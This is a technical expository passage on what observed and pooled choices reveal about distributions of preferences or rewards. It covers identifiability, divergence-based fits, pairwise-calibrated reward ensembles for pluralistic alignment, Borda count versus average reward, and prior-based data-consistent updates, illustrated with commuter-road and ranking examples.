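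The rule can fail when its conditions aren't met. For agents that always choose optimally, the behaviour map jumps from one policy to another, and the fibres in the space of those 40 reward numbers have all 40 dimensions. The map can also lack full rank. Suppose the observer also records choices between a second scenic, quiet road and a plain one. There are now two outputs for two parameters, but both outputs equal θ₁ + θ₂, so they count as only one independent output.

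Bounds on the parameters can make the solution unique even when there are too few outputs. Suppose the observer knows that both weights lie between 0 and 1. The fibre of y is the part of the line θ₁ + θ₂ = y inside the unit square, so z ranges from −min(y, 2 − y)/2 to min(y, 2 − y)/2. For y = 1, this still allows every point on the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). But y = 0 is possible only with weights (0, 0), and y = 2 only with (1, 1). If half the population has y = 0 and the other half has y = 2, the only distribution that fits gives half the agents weights (0, 0) and the other half (1, 1), so the correlation between the weights is 1.

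The solution is no longer unique if a positive share of the agents have values of y strictly between 0 and 2, so a population in which y varies continuously over that range always has infinitely many solutions. Uniqueness also requires the bounds, and an observer who can't rule out that some people dislike quiet can't rule out a weight below 0.

Having as many outputs as parameters does not guarantee uniqueness either. Suppose two roads differ only in scenery, and each commuter puts some weight θ on it. The records show how unevenly each commuter's choices are split but omit the road names for privacy. An observer who sees an 88–12 split can infer that θ is about 2 or about −2, but not which. There is one parameter, θ, and one output, |θ|, but each positive output fits two rewards.

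For maps like this one, Marcy and Morrison construct a continuous family of solutions by dividing the probability among the map's branches. Here, a fraction w of the agents at each value of |θ| could like scenery and the rest could dislike it, where w is anything from 0 to 1 and can vary with |θ|. Bergstrom and colleagues note that nonlinear maps often have this problem even when outputs outnumber parameters. For example, recording how long each commuter hesitates would not help if hesitation also depends only on the strength of the preference, not its direction.

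### When no distribution fits

At least one consistent distribution exists whenever every observed behaviour has some reward that produces it. Picking one reward from each fibre and assigning it to every agent with that behaviour gives such a distribution. In the two-feature example, setting z = 0 makes this choice. When there are infinitely many fibres, the choice must also be measurable to define a distribution. *Some Notes on Standard Borel and Related Spaces* (2008) shows that a Borel measurable choice, the standard kind, can be impossible, but that a slightly weaker kind exists under mild conditions. *Measures and all that* (2014) uses such a choice to prove that if a behaviour map reaches every behaviour, its pushforward reaches every distribution of behaviour.

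Butler and colleagues' 2017 definition requires the distribution of parameters to have a density, so there may be no solution under it even when infinitely many distributions fit the behaviour. For example, if every agent has exactly y = 2, all consistent distributions lie on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2. A line has no area, so none of these distributions has a density in the plane.

The more serious failure occurs when some observed behaviour lies outside the range of the map. Suppose again that both weights lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. The observer finds that 60% of commuters have y = 1, 20% have y = 2 and 20% have y = 3. A commuter with y = 3 takes the scenic, quiet road about 95% of the time. No permitted weights produce y = 3, so no distribution of permitted weights fits. Estimation error alone can cause this, because many commuters whose true y is 2 will have estimates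 above 2.

The observer can then look for the reward distribution whose pushforward is closest to the data. Li and colleagues prove that the answer depends on how the observer measures closeness. The φ-divergences, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same behaviour and ignore how far apart different behaviours are. When a best fit exists under such a measure, its pushforward is the observed distribution restricted to the possible behaviours and rescaled to sum to 100%. The commuters with y = 3 drop out, leaving 75% with y = 1 and 25% with y = 2. Every candidate gives y = 3 a probability of zero, so that behaviour adds the same amount to the divergence for all of them, and keeping the remaining proportions unchanged minimises the rest.

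Wasserstein distance instead measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Li and colleagues prove that a best fit under this measure moves each impossible behaviour to the nearest possible one. The commuters with y = 3 move to y = 2, which gives 60% with y = 1 and 40% with y = 2:

| y | Observed | Best fit by φ-divergence | Best fit by Wasserstein distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
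| 1 | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Only the weights (1, 1) produce y = 2, so the estimated share of commuters who put the maximum weight on both features is 25% by one measure and 40% by the other. Neither measure determines how commuters with y = 1 divide their weight between the features, because the choice of measure affects only the distribution of behaviour, and the same set of weights produces y = 1 in either case.

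In an example by Li and colleagues, half the data are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, which is the range of the map, and the other half lie on a ring of radius 2. The φ-divergence fit is uniform over the disc and is unaffected by the data on the ring. The Wasserstein fit keeps half the probability inside the disc and puts the other half on its edge. In a study of rewards, a similar concentration of agents at the largest permitted weights may mean that the analyst set the limits too tight.

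The order of the comparison can also matter. Li and colleagues compute the divergence of the fitted distribution from the observed one. If an analyst swaps the two in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as maximum likelihood effectively does, the divergence is infinite for every candidate, because each gives zero probability to some of the observed behaviour. If no candidate can produce any of the observed behaviour, a φ-divergence cannot distinguish between the candidates, while Wasserstein distance still gives an answer.

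The appropriate treatment depends on why the impossible behaviour appeared. Dropping it is reasonable if the records were corrupted independently of the commuters' true preferences. Moving it to the nearest possible value is more reasonable if those commuters have y = 2 and the excess is estimation error, though the same error will also have shifted estimates that stayed within the range. If some commuters do put a weight of 1.5 on each feature, both treatments give the wrong answer, and the observer should widen the bounds.

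## What do pooled choices reveal about differing preferences?

So far the observer has known how each agent behaves, but most datasets of human feedback on AI systems contain only pooled comparisons of responses. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that large datasets are often anonymous or contain too few comparisons per person. The observer may learn that 60% of people prefer response A to response B and that 60% prefer C to D, but not whether these are the same people.

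Each pair of options has its own behaviour map. A distribution of rewards is consistent with pooled data if its pushforward under each map matches the observed split for that pair. It doesn't have to match the combinations of choices people made across pairs, because the data don't include them.

### Three options, two at a time

Suppose people compare A, B and C in pairs, always pick the option they rank higher, and split 50–50 on every pair. These two populations both fit:

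| Ranking, best first | Polarised population | Evenly spread population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 50% | 16.7% |
| C, B, A | 50% | 16.7% |
| A, C, B | 0% | 16.7% |
| B, C, A | 0% | 16.7% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 16.7% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 16.7% |

B is nobody's first choice in the polarised population and the first choice of a third of the evenly spread one.

The table lists each ranking next to its reverse. A ranking and its reverse disagree about every pair, so equal numbers of people holding them split 50–50 on every pair. An analyst can therefore replace two people who hold a ranking and its reverse with two who hold a different ranking and its reverse, without changing any of the splits. Every population that fits the data comes from such swaps. Since a ranking and its reverse have the same middle option, the data don't determine how often each option comes second, and B's share of first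 choices can be anything from zero to one half.

Counting dimensions confirms this. The six weights sum to 1, so five are free. The three pairs give three constraints, which leaves two unidentified directions. The same swaps work when the splits are not 50–50, as long as some ranking and its reverse both have supporters. If everyone prefers A to B and B to C, only one population fits.

Pooled pairwise choices identify the average position of each option in people's rankings, but not how many people put it first. B's position in a person's ranking is 1 plus the number of options that the person puts above it. Its average position is 1, plus the share of people who prefer A to B, plus the share who prefer C to B. This equals 2 in every population that fits the pooled choices.

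*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) concludes that no method can use pairwise data to guarantee that a system produces each response in exact proportion to the number of people who like it best. In this example, the correct share for B could be either zero or one third, and the comparisons are consistent with both.

### Four options and every possible menu

Choices from larger menus add information, and with three options they add enough to determine the share of people with each ranking. Anyone who takes B from the menu {B, C} but not from {A, B, C} must rank A first, B second and C third, so the share of people with that ranking is B's share of the smaller menu minus its share of the larger one. This gives 50% − 0% = 50% in the polarised population and 50% − 33.3% = 16.7% in the evenly spread one. The shares for the other five rankings can be found the same way, using only pooled shares.

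Economists call a distribution of preferences that generates choice frequencies in this way a random utility model. The theory goes back to work by Block and Marschak in 1960. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, notes that the distribution is generally not unique and credits the classic example to a 1998 work by Fishburn. Four options are enough:

| | Half the people | The other half |
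| --- | --- | --- |
| Population 1 | a, b, c, d | b, a, d, c |
| Population 2 | a, b, d, c | b, a, c, d |

Both populations produce the same frequencies on every menu. When a and b are both available, half the people take a and half take b, whatever else is on offer. When only one of them is available, everyone takes it. The only menu left is {c, d}, from which half of each population takes c and half takes d.

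Yet the people who prefer a to b all prefer c to d in Population 1 and d to c in Population 2. A developer building a version of a chatbot for people who prefer a to b would not know whether to give them c or d. Pooled data cannot link a person's choice from {a, b} to the same person's choice from {c, d}, and no single choice from any menu reveals both comparisons.

The gap widens quickly as options are added:

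| Options | Free weights on rankings | Numbers from all pairs | Numbers from all menus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 23 | 6 | 17 |
| 5 | 119 | 10 | 49 |

With four options, a distribution over the 24 possible strict rankings has 23 free parameters. Choice probabilities supply only 17 independent numbers, with one from each of the six pairs, two from each of the four triples, and three from the full menu. Six dimensions of the distribution therefore remain unidentified, even with unlimited data from every menu. Restrictions on preferences can make the distribution identifiable, as when all the options are lotteries and everyone maximises expected utility.

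### Fitting the shares with a few rewards

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that, without annotators' identities, infinitely many mixtures of preferences generate the same pairwise shares. They accept that the true distribution cannot be recovered and set out to find any one of these mixtures.

They look for an ensemble, which is a list of k reward functions with weights that sum to 1. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, let p\*(x, y₁, y₂) be the share of annotators who prefer y₁. Let p̂(x, y₁, y₂) be the total weight of the reward functions that score y₁ higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

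E[(p̂(x, y₁, y₂) − p\*(x, y₁, y₂))²] ≤ ε,

where E averages over prompts and over pairs of responses that a base model generates. If ε = 0, the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, which makes it a consistent distribution with finitely many rewards.

The polarised population, with two reward functions, and the evenly spread population, with six, are both perfectly calibrated. Halpern and colleagues favour small ensembles because they are cheaper to train and run, and because they think extreme personalisation encourages echo chambers. This preference selects the polarised population. When every pair splits 50–50, an ensemble of two must consist of a ranking and its reverse, so one of the three options is nobody's first choice.

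The choice of ensemble can affect what users see. One proposed use of an ensemble is to train a separate language model on each reward function and answer each request with a model drawn at random according to the weights. If each model gives the response that its reward function scores highest, users never see B under the polarised ensemble and see it a third of the time under the evenly spread one. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise calibration does not guarantee the right shares of first choices, and that no method could guarantee them from pairwise comparisons alone.

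#### How hard it is to find an ensemble

For m responses to a single prompt, a perfectly calibrated ensemble with at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward functions always exists. That is 46 for ten responses. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in polynomial time, even if it receives every share exactly, unless P = NP. (P = NP would mean, roughly, that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt it.)

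The difficulty lies in distinguishing possible shares from impossible ones. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of these three comparisons, so the percentages can total at most 200%. These total 210%, so no population could produce them. With many responses, such conflicts are much harder to spot. A fast method for finding ensembles would also detect these conflicts, and could then be used to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest of a given list of head-to-head results, a problem known to be hard.

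Approximate calibration takes few reward functions. If k annotators are drawn at random and each one's reward function gets a weight of 1/k, the ensemble behaves like an opinion poll of k people on any pair. Its expected squared error is p\*(1 − p\*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one possible draw must do as well as the average, so some ensemble of about 1/(4ε) reward functions has a mean squared error of at most ε. For ε = 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points, 25 are enough, however many annotators and responses there are. This proves that the ensemble exists but doesn't give a way to find it, since the analyst doesn't know the annotators' reward functions.

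Another theorem covers outliers, which are reward functions that disagree with annotators far more often than the best reward function would. An analyst can remove them without knowing the true shares, but the guarantee is loose. For ε = 0.01, one setting of the theorem limits outliers to 25% of the weight and allows the typical error to rise from 10 to 35 percentage points after they are removed. Removing outliers can also remove a small group of annotators with real but unusual preferences from the estimate.

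#### The experiments

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one reward model at a time. Each new model trains on the gap between the observed shares and the ensemble's current predictions, after which the method recalculates all the weights. They fitted eight reward models, starting from versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B, to each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Annotators per pair | Average share choosing the majority response |
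| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (reward models, not people) | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

On all four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower calibration error on prompts kept out of training than any single deterministic reward could achieve. The gains tapered off at around six models. Models within an ensemble also ranked new responses differently from one another, though less so on the Reddit data.

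A deterministic reward is easy to beat because it predicts that everyone will prefer the same response. On a 63–37 split, it is wrong by at least 37 percentage points. A single reward with softmax noise could predict 63% for that pair, but the comparison doesn't include one. A good score also can't show that the ensemble resembles the annotators, because every distribution of rewards that gives the same pairwise shares gets the same score.

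The observed shares are also rough estimates. With four annotators, a true 50–50 split comes out unanimous one time in eight. Halpern and colleagues show that this sampling error adds the same expected amount to every ensemble's score, so with enough pairs it doesn't change which ensemble fits best.

### Disagreement or noise?

Pairwise calibration attributes every split in choices to differences between people. The standard approach assumes a single shared reward and attributes splits to noise under the Bradley–Terry model (softmax choice between two options). For a single pair, both explanations fit equally well. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that some people may see no difference between the options, so forcing them to choose can make ties look like disagreement.

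With three or more options, pooled data can sometimes rule out a shared Bradley–Terry reward. Suppose half the people have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent. Then 69% prefer A to B, 69% prefer B to C and 74% prefer A to C. If everyone shared one Bradley–Terry reward, the odds for A over C would be the product of the other two odds, so 83% would prefer A to C. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be a Bradley–Terry model. The mismatch shows that the shared-reward model is missing something, but not which mixture is right or whether people's choices just have a different kind of noise.

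Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, try to estimate the spread of opinion about each response from pooled comparisons. They tested their method on a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without giving the model the criterion used for each comparison. In one version of the method, the responses accounted for 89% of the estimated variation in reward on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined, a drop that correctly indicated the hidden conflict between the two criteria.

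To get these figures, that version assumes that opinions of each response are normally distributed and that a person's opinion of one response is independent of their opinion of the other. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, even in a normal model of this kind, pairwise data do not identify both the means and the standard deviations. Doubling all of them leaves every choice probability the same. It also leaves the percentages above unchanged, because they are ratios of variances, but it changes the absolute amount of disagreement.

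### Why the average reward is lost too

A developer who trains one model for everybody may need only the average reward, not the whole distribution. Shirali and colleagues give a reason to focus on the average. The zero point of a person's reward scale cannot be inferred from their choices, so adding 100 to all of one person's rewards should not change the combined ranking. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards meet this requirement, which rules out, for example, maximising the reward of the worst-off person.

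Pooled comparisons do not identify the average either. In each of these populations, people follow the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1 and choose A over B about 60% of the time:

| How much more reward people get from A than from B | Share choosing A | Average difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone: +0.41 | 60% | +0.41 |
| 65% of people: +2.48; 35%: −6.91 | 60% | −0.81 |
| 65% of people: +2.48; 35%: −20 | 60% | −5.39 |
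| 40% of people: +20; 60%: −0.69 | 60% | +7.58 |

In the second row, the majority choose A about 92% of the time and the minority almost never do, so A's share is 0.65 × 0.923 + 0.35 × 0.001 = 0.60. The average reward difference (A minus B) is 0.65 × 2.48 − 0.35 × 6.91 = −0.81, so B has the higher average reward even though A is chosen more often.

The average difference can change so much because the probabilities flatten out at the extremes. Someone with a difference of −6.91 already picks B 99.9% of the time, so changing the difference to −20 barely affects that person's choices. But when 35% of people make this change, the average difference falls by 4.6.

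Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, for any method of estimating rewards and any number C, however large, there are two equally common types of annotator for whom the squared distance between the estimate and the true average exceeds C. This holds even if the data contain the exact choice probabilities, and even after the zero point is shifted to make the distance as small as possible.

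Their proof compares two populations choosing between a and b. In the first, everyone values b at log 2 ≈ 0.69 more than a. In the second, half the people value b at log κ more, and the other half at log((κ + 4)/(2κ − 1)) more, where κ is a large number. In both populations people choose a exactly one third of the time. But the average advantage of b is 0.69 in the first population, whereas in the second it is 3.11 for κ = 1,000 and 6.56 for κ = 1,000,000. Since the data are the same, any method has to give the same answer for both populations, and for large κ that answer is far off for at least one of them.

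Here b has the higher average in both populations, so a method could still get the order right. But Siththaranjan and colleagues had already shown that, even with unlimited comparisons, every deterministic method ranks the options wrongly for some population. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any choice model in which probabilities vary continuously with rewards, as long as there are at least two options and two types of people. They also set a weaker target, which requires a method only to beat guessing by some fixed margin, using a sample size that depends only on the average rewards.

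One of their proofs starts with people who all value A at 1 more than B. It multiplies their rewards by 100 and mixes them with indifferent people, so that they make up 1% of the new population. The average difference is still 1, but only 50.5% of choices now go to A. If the original group had preferred B by the same amount, the figure would be 49.5%. Further dilution brings both figures arbitrarily close to 50%, so no fixed sample size is large enough to tell which option has the higher average value in every population.

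More data would eventually distinguish 50.5% from 49.5%, but no amount would distinguish the populations in the 60% table, apart from differences due to rounding. These are worst-case results. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the standard method ranks options by their average reward if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, apart from some unusual distributions.

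The average also depends on how comparable people's scales are, since choices reveal rewards only relative to each person's own τ. Someone who cares intensely about getting B and someone who cares mildly but chooses very consistently could both have a difference of −6.91, and averaging would treat them the same.

### What the standard method estimates instead

The standard method still produces a reward from pooled data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, this reward ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option wins against the alternatives. For people who choose without noise, this gives the same order as the average positions in the three-option example. Pooled data identify the Borda count because it depends only on the pairwise shares, but it can differ sharply from the average reward.

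Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference between average reward and Borda count with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the students who rate it come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. A minority need that information badly. Mentioning the grant has the higher average reward but the lower Borda count, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Giving more weight to strong preferences would fix this case, but they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

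The Borda count also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people and three responses. One type values the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, 5. If the third response makes up 2% of the alternatives in the dataset and the other two are equally common, the second response also beats the first on Borda count. Raising the third response's share to 4% puts the first response ahead, although nobody's preferences have changed.

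To see how often this could happen with real opinions, they estimated rewards for groups of respondents in 19 Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of the 1,519 questions, changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could have altered the Borda ranking, and for 136 of those it could have changed the top answer.

### Labels from every type of person

Developers who know who gave each label can recover information that pooling loses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if developers can weight each individual's labels separately, the standard method can recover any weighted average of people's preference parameters. Shirali and colleagues offer a partial correction that needs only pairs of comparisons by the same person, and a full solution that needs a label from every type of person on every pair of options.

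The full solution keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose three equally common types value A over B by 2, 2 and −6. Pooled choices favour A by 59% to 41%, but the average difference is −0.67. Under the Bradley–Terry model, all three choose A with a probability of 0.19% and all three choose B with a probability of 1.42%. The logarithm of the ratio is −2, which is the sum of the three differences, and dividing by three gives the correct average. The general rule is

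log(P(all choose A)/P(all choose B)) = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ,

where dᵢ is the difference for type i and n is the number of types.

This approach discards 98.4% of the labelled pairs in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no training objective of the usual form can use the discarded pairs and still guarantee the best policy for the average reward. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, which uses all the data but requires more training compute and storage.

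They tested the unanimity method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on chatbot conversations labelled by simulated annotators, a third of whom preferred long texts, a third medium and a third short. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. Unanimous labels also raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

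The experiment doesn't capture the method's main drawback, wasted pairs, because the simulated annotators relabelled each pair until they agreed. The score of 89.6% also shows that anonymous labels can do fairly well when the population is favourable. A developer who has only the pooled shares from real annotators can't check whether their population is favourable.

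## How does a prior select one answer?

Many distributions of rewards fit the same behaviour, so an analyst needs more than the data to choose one. A common approach is to start from a prior distribution of rewards across agents and change it just enough to fit the observed behaviour. Butler and colleagues set out the standard method in their 2017 paper. The resulting distribution reproduces the behaviour exactly, but only the prior determines the split among rewards that produce the same behaviour.

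### The update

In the earlier example with six rankings of A, B and C, 50% of agents take A, 30% take B and 20% take C. Suppose the analyst's prior predicts 40%, 30% and 30%. It has too few agents taking A, so the analyst multiplies the probability of both rewards that lead to A by 50/40 = 1.25. The rewards that lead to C get a multiplier of 20/30, and those that lead to B stay as they are:

| Reward (θ_A, θ_B, θ_C) | Choice | Prior | Multiplier | Updated |
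| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1, 0) | A | 30% | 1.25 | 37.5% |
| (2, 0, 1) | A | 10% | 1.25 | 12.5% |
| (1, 2, 0) | B | 15% | 1 | 15% |
| (0, 2, 1) | B | 15% | 1 | 15% |
| (1, 0, 2) | C | 15% | 0.67 | 10% |
| (0, 1, 2) | C | 15% | 0.67 | 10% |

The updated distribution fits the data. Among agents who take A, the two rewards keep their three-to-one ratio from the prior. If A were withdrawn, 67.5% of agents would take B, compared with 55% if the prior had put equal weight on all six rewards.

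For continuous rewards, let f_prior(θ) be the prior density, f_obs(y) the density of observed behaviour, and f_pred(y) the density of the behaviour that the prior predicts, which is the density of its pushforward. By the disintegration theorem, the prior splits into f_pred and a conditional distribution on each fibre. The density of that conditional distribution is f_prior(θ)/f_pred(G(θ)). Keeping the conditional distributions and replacing f_pred with f_obs gives

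f_new(θ) = f_prior(θ) · f_obs(G(θ)) / f_pred(G(θ)).

The formula needs no normalising constant because each conditional distribution integrates to 1 over its fibre, leaving the integral of f_obs, which is also 1. The multiplier f_obs/f_pred depends on θ only through the behaviour G(θ), so, as Bergstrom and colleagues note, it is constant on each fibre. The update therefore changes the total probability of each fibre but keeps the prior's conditional distribution within it.

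### Conditions and computation

Butler and colleagues state two conditions. The predicted behaviour must have a density relative to some reference measure, and some constant C must satisfy f_obs(y) ≤ C · f_pred(y) for almost every y. The updated distribution exists even without such a C, as long as the prior gives positive probability to every set of behaviours that has positive probability in the data. With C, an analyst can sample from the updated distribution by drawing rewards from the prior and keeping each draw with probability equal to its multiplier divided by C. On average, this keeps a fraction 1/C of the draws.

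Averaging the multiplier over draws from the prior can reveal a prior that fails, because the average is 1 if the conditions hold. In Bergstrom and colleagues' example of metal rods, the average over 2,000 draws was 1.006. When they replaced the data with temperatures that the prior couldn't fully account for, it fell to 0.51. For the scenic, quiet road, suppose y = θ₁ + θ₂ is normal with mean 2 and variance 1, and the prior makes both weights uniform between 0 and 1. Under this prior, y can only be between 0 and 2. That range contains 48% of the observed distribution, so the average multiplier is about 0.48.

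The method works well with many parameters because it only requires estimating densities of behaviour. Butler and colleagues applied it to a model of fluid flow with 100 parameters and one pressure reading. They kept 2,781 of 10,000 prior draws, and the average multiplier was 0.997. Their error bounds worsen as the number of outputs grows, but not as the number of parameters does. The drawback for inferring rewards is that the prior alone determines how probability is spread within each fibre, and with 100 parameters and one output, the fibres have 99 dimensions.

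Butler and colleagues also work out how errors affect the updated distribution. If the observed distribution of behaviour is wrong by some amount in total variation (a standard distance between distributions), the updated distribution is wrong by the same amount. An error in the prior's conditional distributions also carries over in full, averaged over the observed behaviours. More data reduce the first error but not the second.

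### Jeffrey's rule and the closest consistent distribution

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed the same operation in 1965 as a rule for changing beliefs on uncertain evidence. Suppose the events E₁, E₂, … cover all possibilities without overlapping, and new evidence leads someone to give them the probabilities m₁, m₂, …. Jeffrey's rule gives any event A the new probability

q(A) = Σ mᵢ · p(A | Eᵢ),

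where p is the old distribution. Ordinary conditioning is the case in which one mᵢ is 1. Wagner (1992), in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, stresses that the rule depends on two judgements. The new probability of each Eᵢ must be mᵢ, and the probabilities within each Eᵢ must be the same as before, so that q(A | Eᵢ) = p(A | Eᵢ). If the events are fibres and the mᵢ are the observed shares of each behaviour, the rule is exactly the update in the table.

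Another way to arrive at the update is to ask which consistent distribution is closest to the prior. Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a distribution μ is from the prior μ₀:

D(μ‖μ₀) = ∫ log(f(θ)/f_prior(θ)) f(θ) dθ,

where f is the density of μ. It is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The ratio of densities inside the logarithm is the product of a ratio for the behaviour y = G(θ) and a ratio for the position on the fibre of y. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over μ gives the chain rule:

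D(μ‖μ₀) = D(G#μ‖G#μ₀) + ∫ D(μ_y‖μ₀,y) d(G#μ)(y).

Here μ_y and μ₀,y are the conditional distributions on the fibre of y. Every consistent distribution has G#μ = ν, the observed distribution, so the first term is the same for all of them. The second term cannot be negative, and it is zero only if μ_y = μ₀,y for almost every observed behaviour. Among consistent distributions, only the update meets this condition, so it is the unique closest one as long as the first term is finite.

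With the prior in the table, the update has a relative entropy of 0.030. The two distributions from the first example of rankings, which put everyone who takes A on (2, 1, 0) or on (2, 0, 1), have relative entropies of 0.17 and 0.72.

Jiang, Butler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Data-Consistent Inversion with Multiple Push-forward Constraints* that the update also minimises every other f-divergence (called φ-divergences earlier) from the prior. This is because the data fix the average ratio of new to prior density on each fibre, and a convex penalty on that ratio is smallest when the ratio is constant there. They also point out that a suitable prior can produce any consistent distribution. The simplest such prior is the desired distribution itself, since its multipliers are all 1. Without a prior, the update formula therefore does not single out any consistent distribution.

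Jiang and colleagues extend the method to several separate datasets, such as the pooled choices from different pairs of options. They update on one dataset at a time and keep cycling through them, because each update can spoil the fit to the others. Under certain conditions, the cycle converges to the distribution closest to the prior in relative entropy among those that fit everything. (They found a gap in their published convergence proof and repaired it in late 2026 by adding a condition.)

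For the three options that split 50–50 on every pair, a uniform prior over the six rankings already fits those splits, so the method leaves it unchanged, and B is the first choice of a third of people. A prior with 40% on "A, B, C", 40% on "C, B, A" and 5% on each of the other four rankings also fits, so the method leaves it unchanged too, but B is then the first choice of only 10%.

### Three priors for the scenic, quiet road

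Suppose again that y is normal with mean 2 and variance 1. Let the prior make θ₁ and θ₂ independent and normal with mean 0 and variances a and b. Among agents with a given y, this prior makes θ₁ normal with

mean = a·y/(a + b), variance = ab/(a + b).

The update applies this rule to every y and averages the results over the observed distribution of y. The mean of θ₁ across agents becomes 2a/(a + b), and its variance (a/(a + b))² + ab/(a + b). With a = 9 and b = 1, for example, the prior assigns 90% of any given y to scenery on average. Weights on scenery vary much more than weights on quiet, so a high y is more likely to come from a strong taste for scenery.

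Suppose the city opens two roads, one scenic but noisy and the other quiet but dull. The log-odds of taking the scenic road are θ₁ − θ₂, so agents with θ₁ greater than θ₂ take it more often than not.

| Prior variances of θ₁ and θ₂ | Mean of θ₁ | Mean of θ₂ | Variance of θ₁ | Variance of θ₂ | Correlation | Share with θ₁ > θ₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.33 | 50% |
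| 9 and 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.71 | 0.91 | −0.65 | 78% |
| 1 and 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.91 | 1.71 | −0.65 | 22% |

All three distributions reproduce the observed distribution of y exactly. A planner who asks which of the new roads most commuters will favour gets three different answers, and the existing data cannot show which is right. An analyst who can't defend one prior could report the range of answers under several priors.

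The correlations also come from the prior. The covariance of the updated weights is ab(1 − a − b)/(a + b)², which is negative whenever a + b is greater than 1. In this example, the constant C exists exactly when a + b is greater than 1. So every pair of independent, zero-mean normal priors that meets the sampling condition implies that people who like scenery more tend to like quiet less, whether or not this is true of the commuters.

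White and colleagues give the general formula for linear behaviour maps y = Aθ when everything is normal. Let m₀ and Σ₀ be the prior mean and covariance of the reward parameters, and let ȳ and S be the observed mean and covariance of behaviour. The updated covariance and mean are

Σ_new = (Σ₀⁻¹ + Aᵀ(S⁻¹ − (AΣ₀Aᵀ)⁻¹)A)⁻¹,

m_new = m₀ + Σ_new Aᵀ S⁻¹(ȳ − Am₀).

With A = (1, 1), this reproduces the table.

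Even "closest to the prior" depends on the measure of closeness, although all f-divergences agree. The squared Wasserstein distance, a cost for moving probability, gives a different answer for the prior with variances of 9 and 1. The cheapest way to fit the data is to move each agent straight across the fibres, changing θ₁ and θ₂ by equal amounts. The difference between the weights then stays as it was in the prior, with mean 0. Both weights end up with a mean of 1, and the share of agents with θ₁ greater than θ₂ is 50% instead of 78%. (This treats a unit of weight on scenery and a unit of weight on quiet as equal distances, which is another assumption.)

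### Why a large change does not show identification

The update leaves every conditional distribution on a fibre unchanged, but it still changes the distribution of θ₁. Under the prior with variances of 9 and 1, the mean of θ₁ moves from 0 to 1.8 and its variance falls from 9 to 1.71. Someone looking at a plot of the prior and updated distributions of θ₁ might wrongly conclude that the data had revealed how much commuters care about scenery.

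The overall distribution of θ₁ is an average of its conditional distributions given y, weighted by how common each y is. The data change these weights but not the distribution within any fibre. If θ₁ tends to be higher on fibres with a higher y, giving those fibres more weight raises the average of θ₁. This link between y and θ₁ is partly an assumption of the prior.

Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, explain that, in general, once the identified part of the parameters is held fixed, the prior and posterior distributions of the rest are the same. They add that when the identified part is not held fixed, the data can still change the distribution of an unidentified parameter if the prior links it to an identified one.

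Without such a link, the update doesn't change the distribution of an unidentified quantity. Under the prior with variances of 1 and 1, for example, the difference θ₁ − θ₂ is independent of y, so its distribution stays the same. White and colleagues give a similar example in which the data depend only on the second of two independent parameters. The first parameter has a true mean of 0.2 and a true variance of 0.06, but its mean and variance remain at their prior values of 0.4 and 0.15 after the update.

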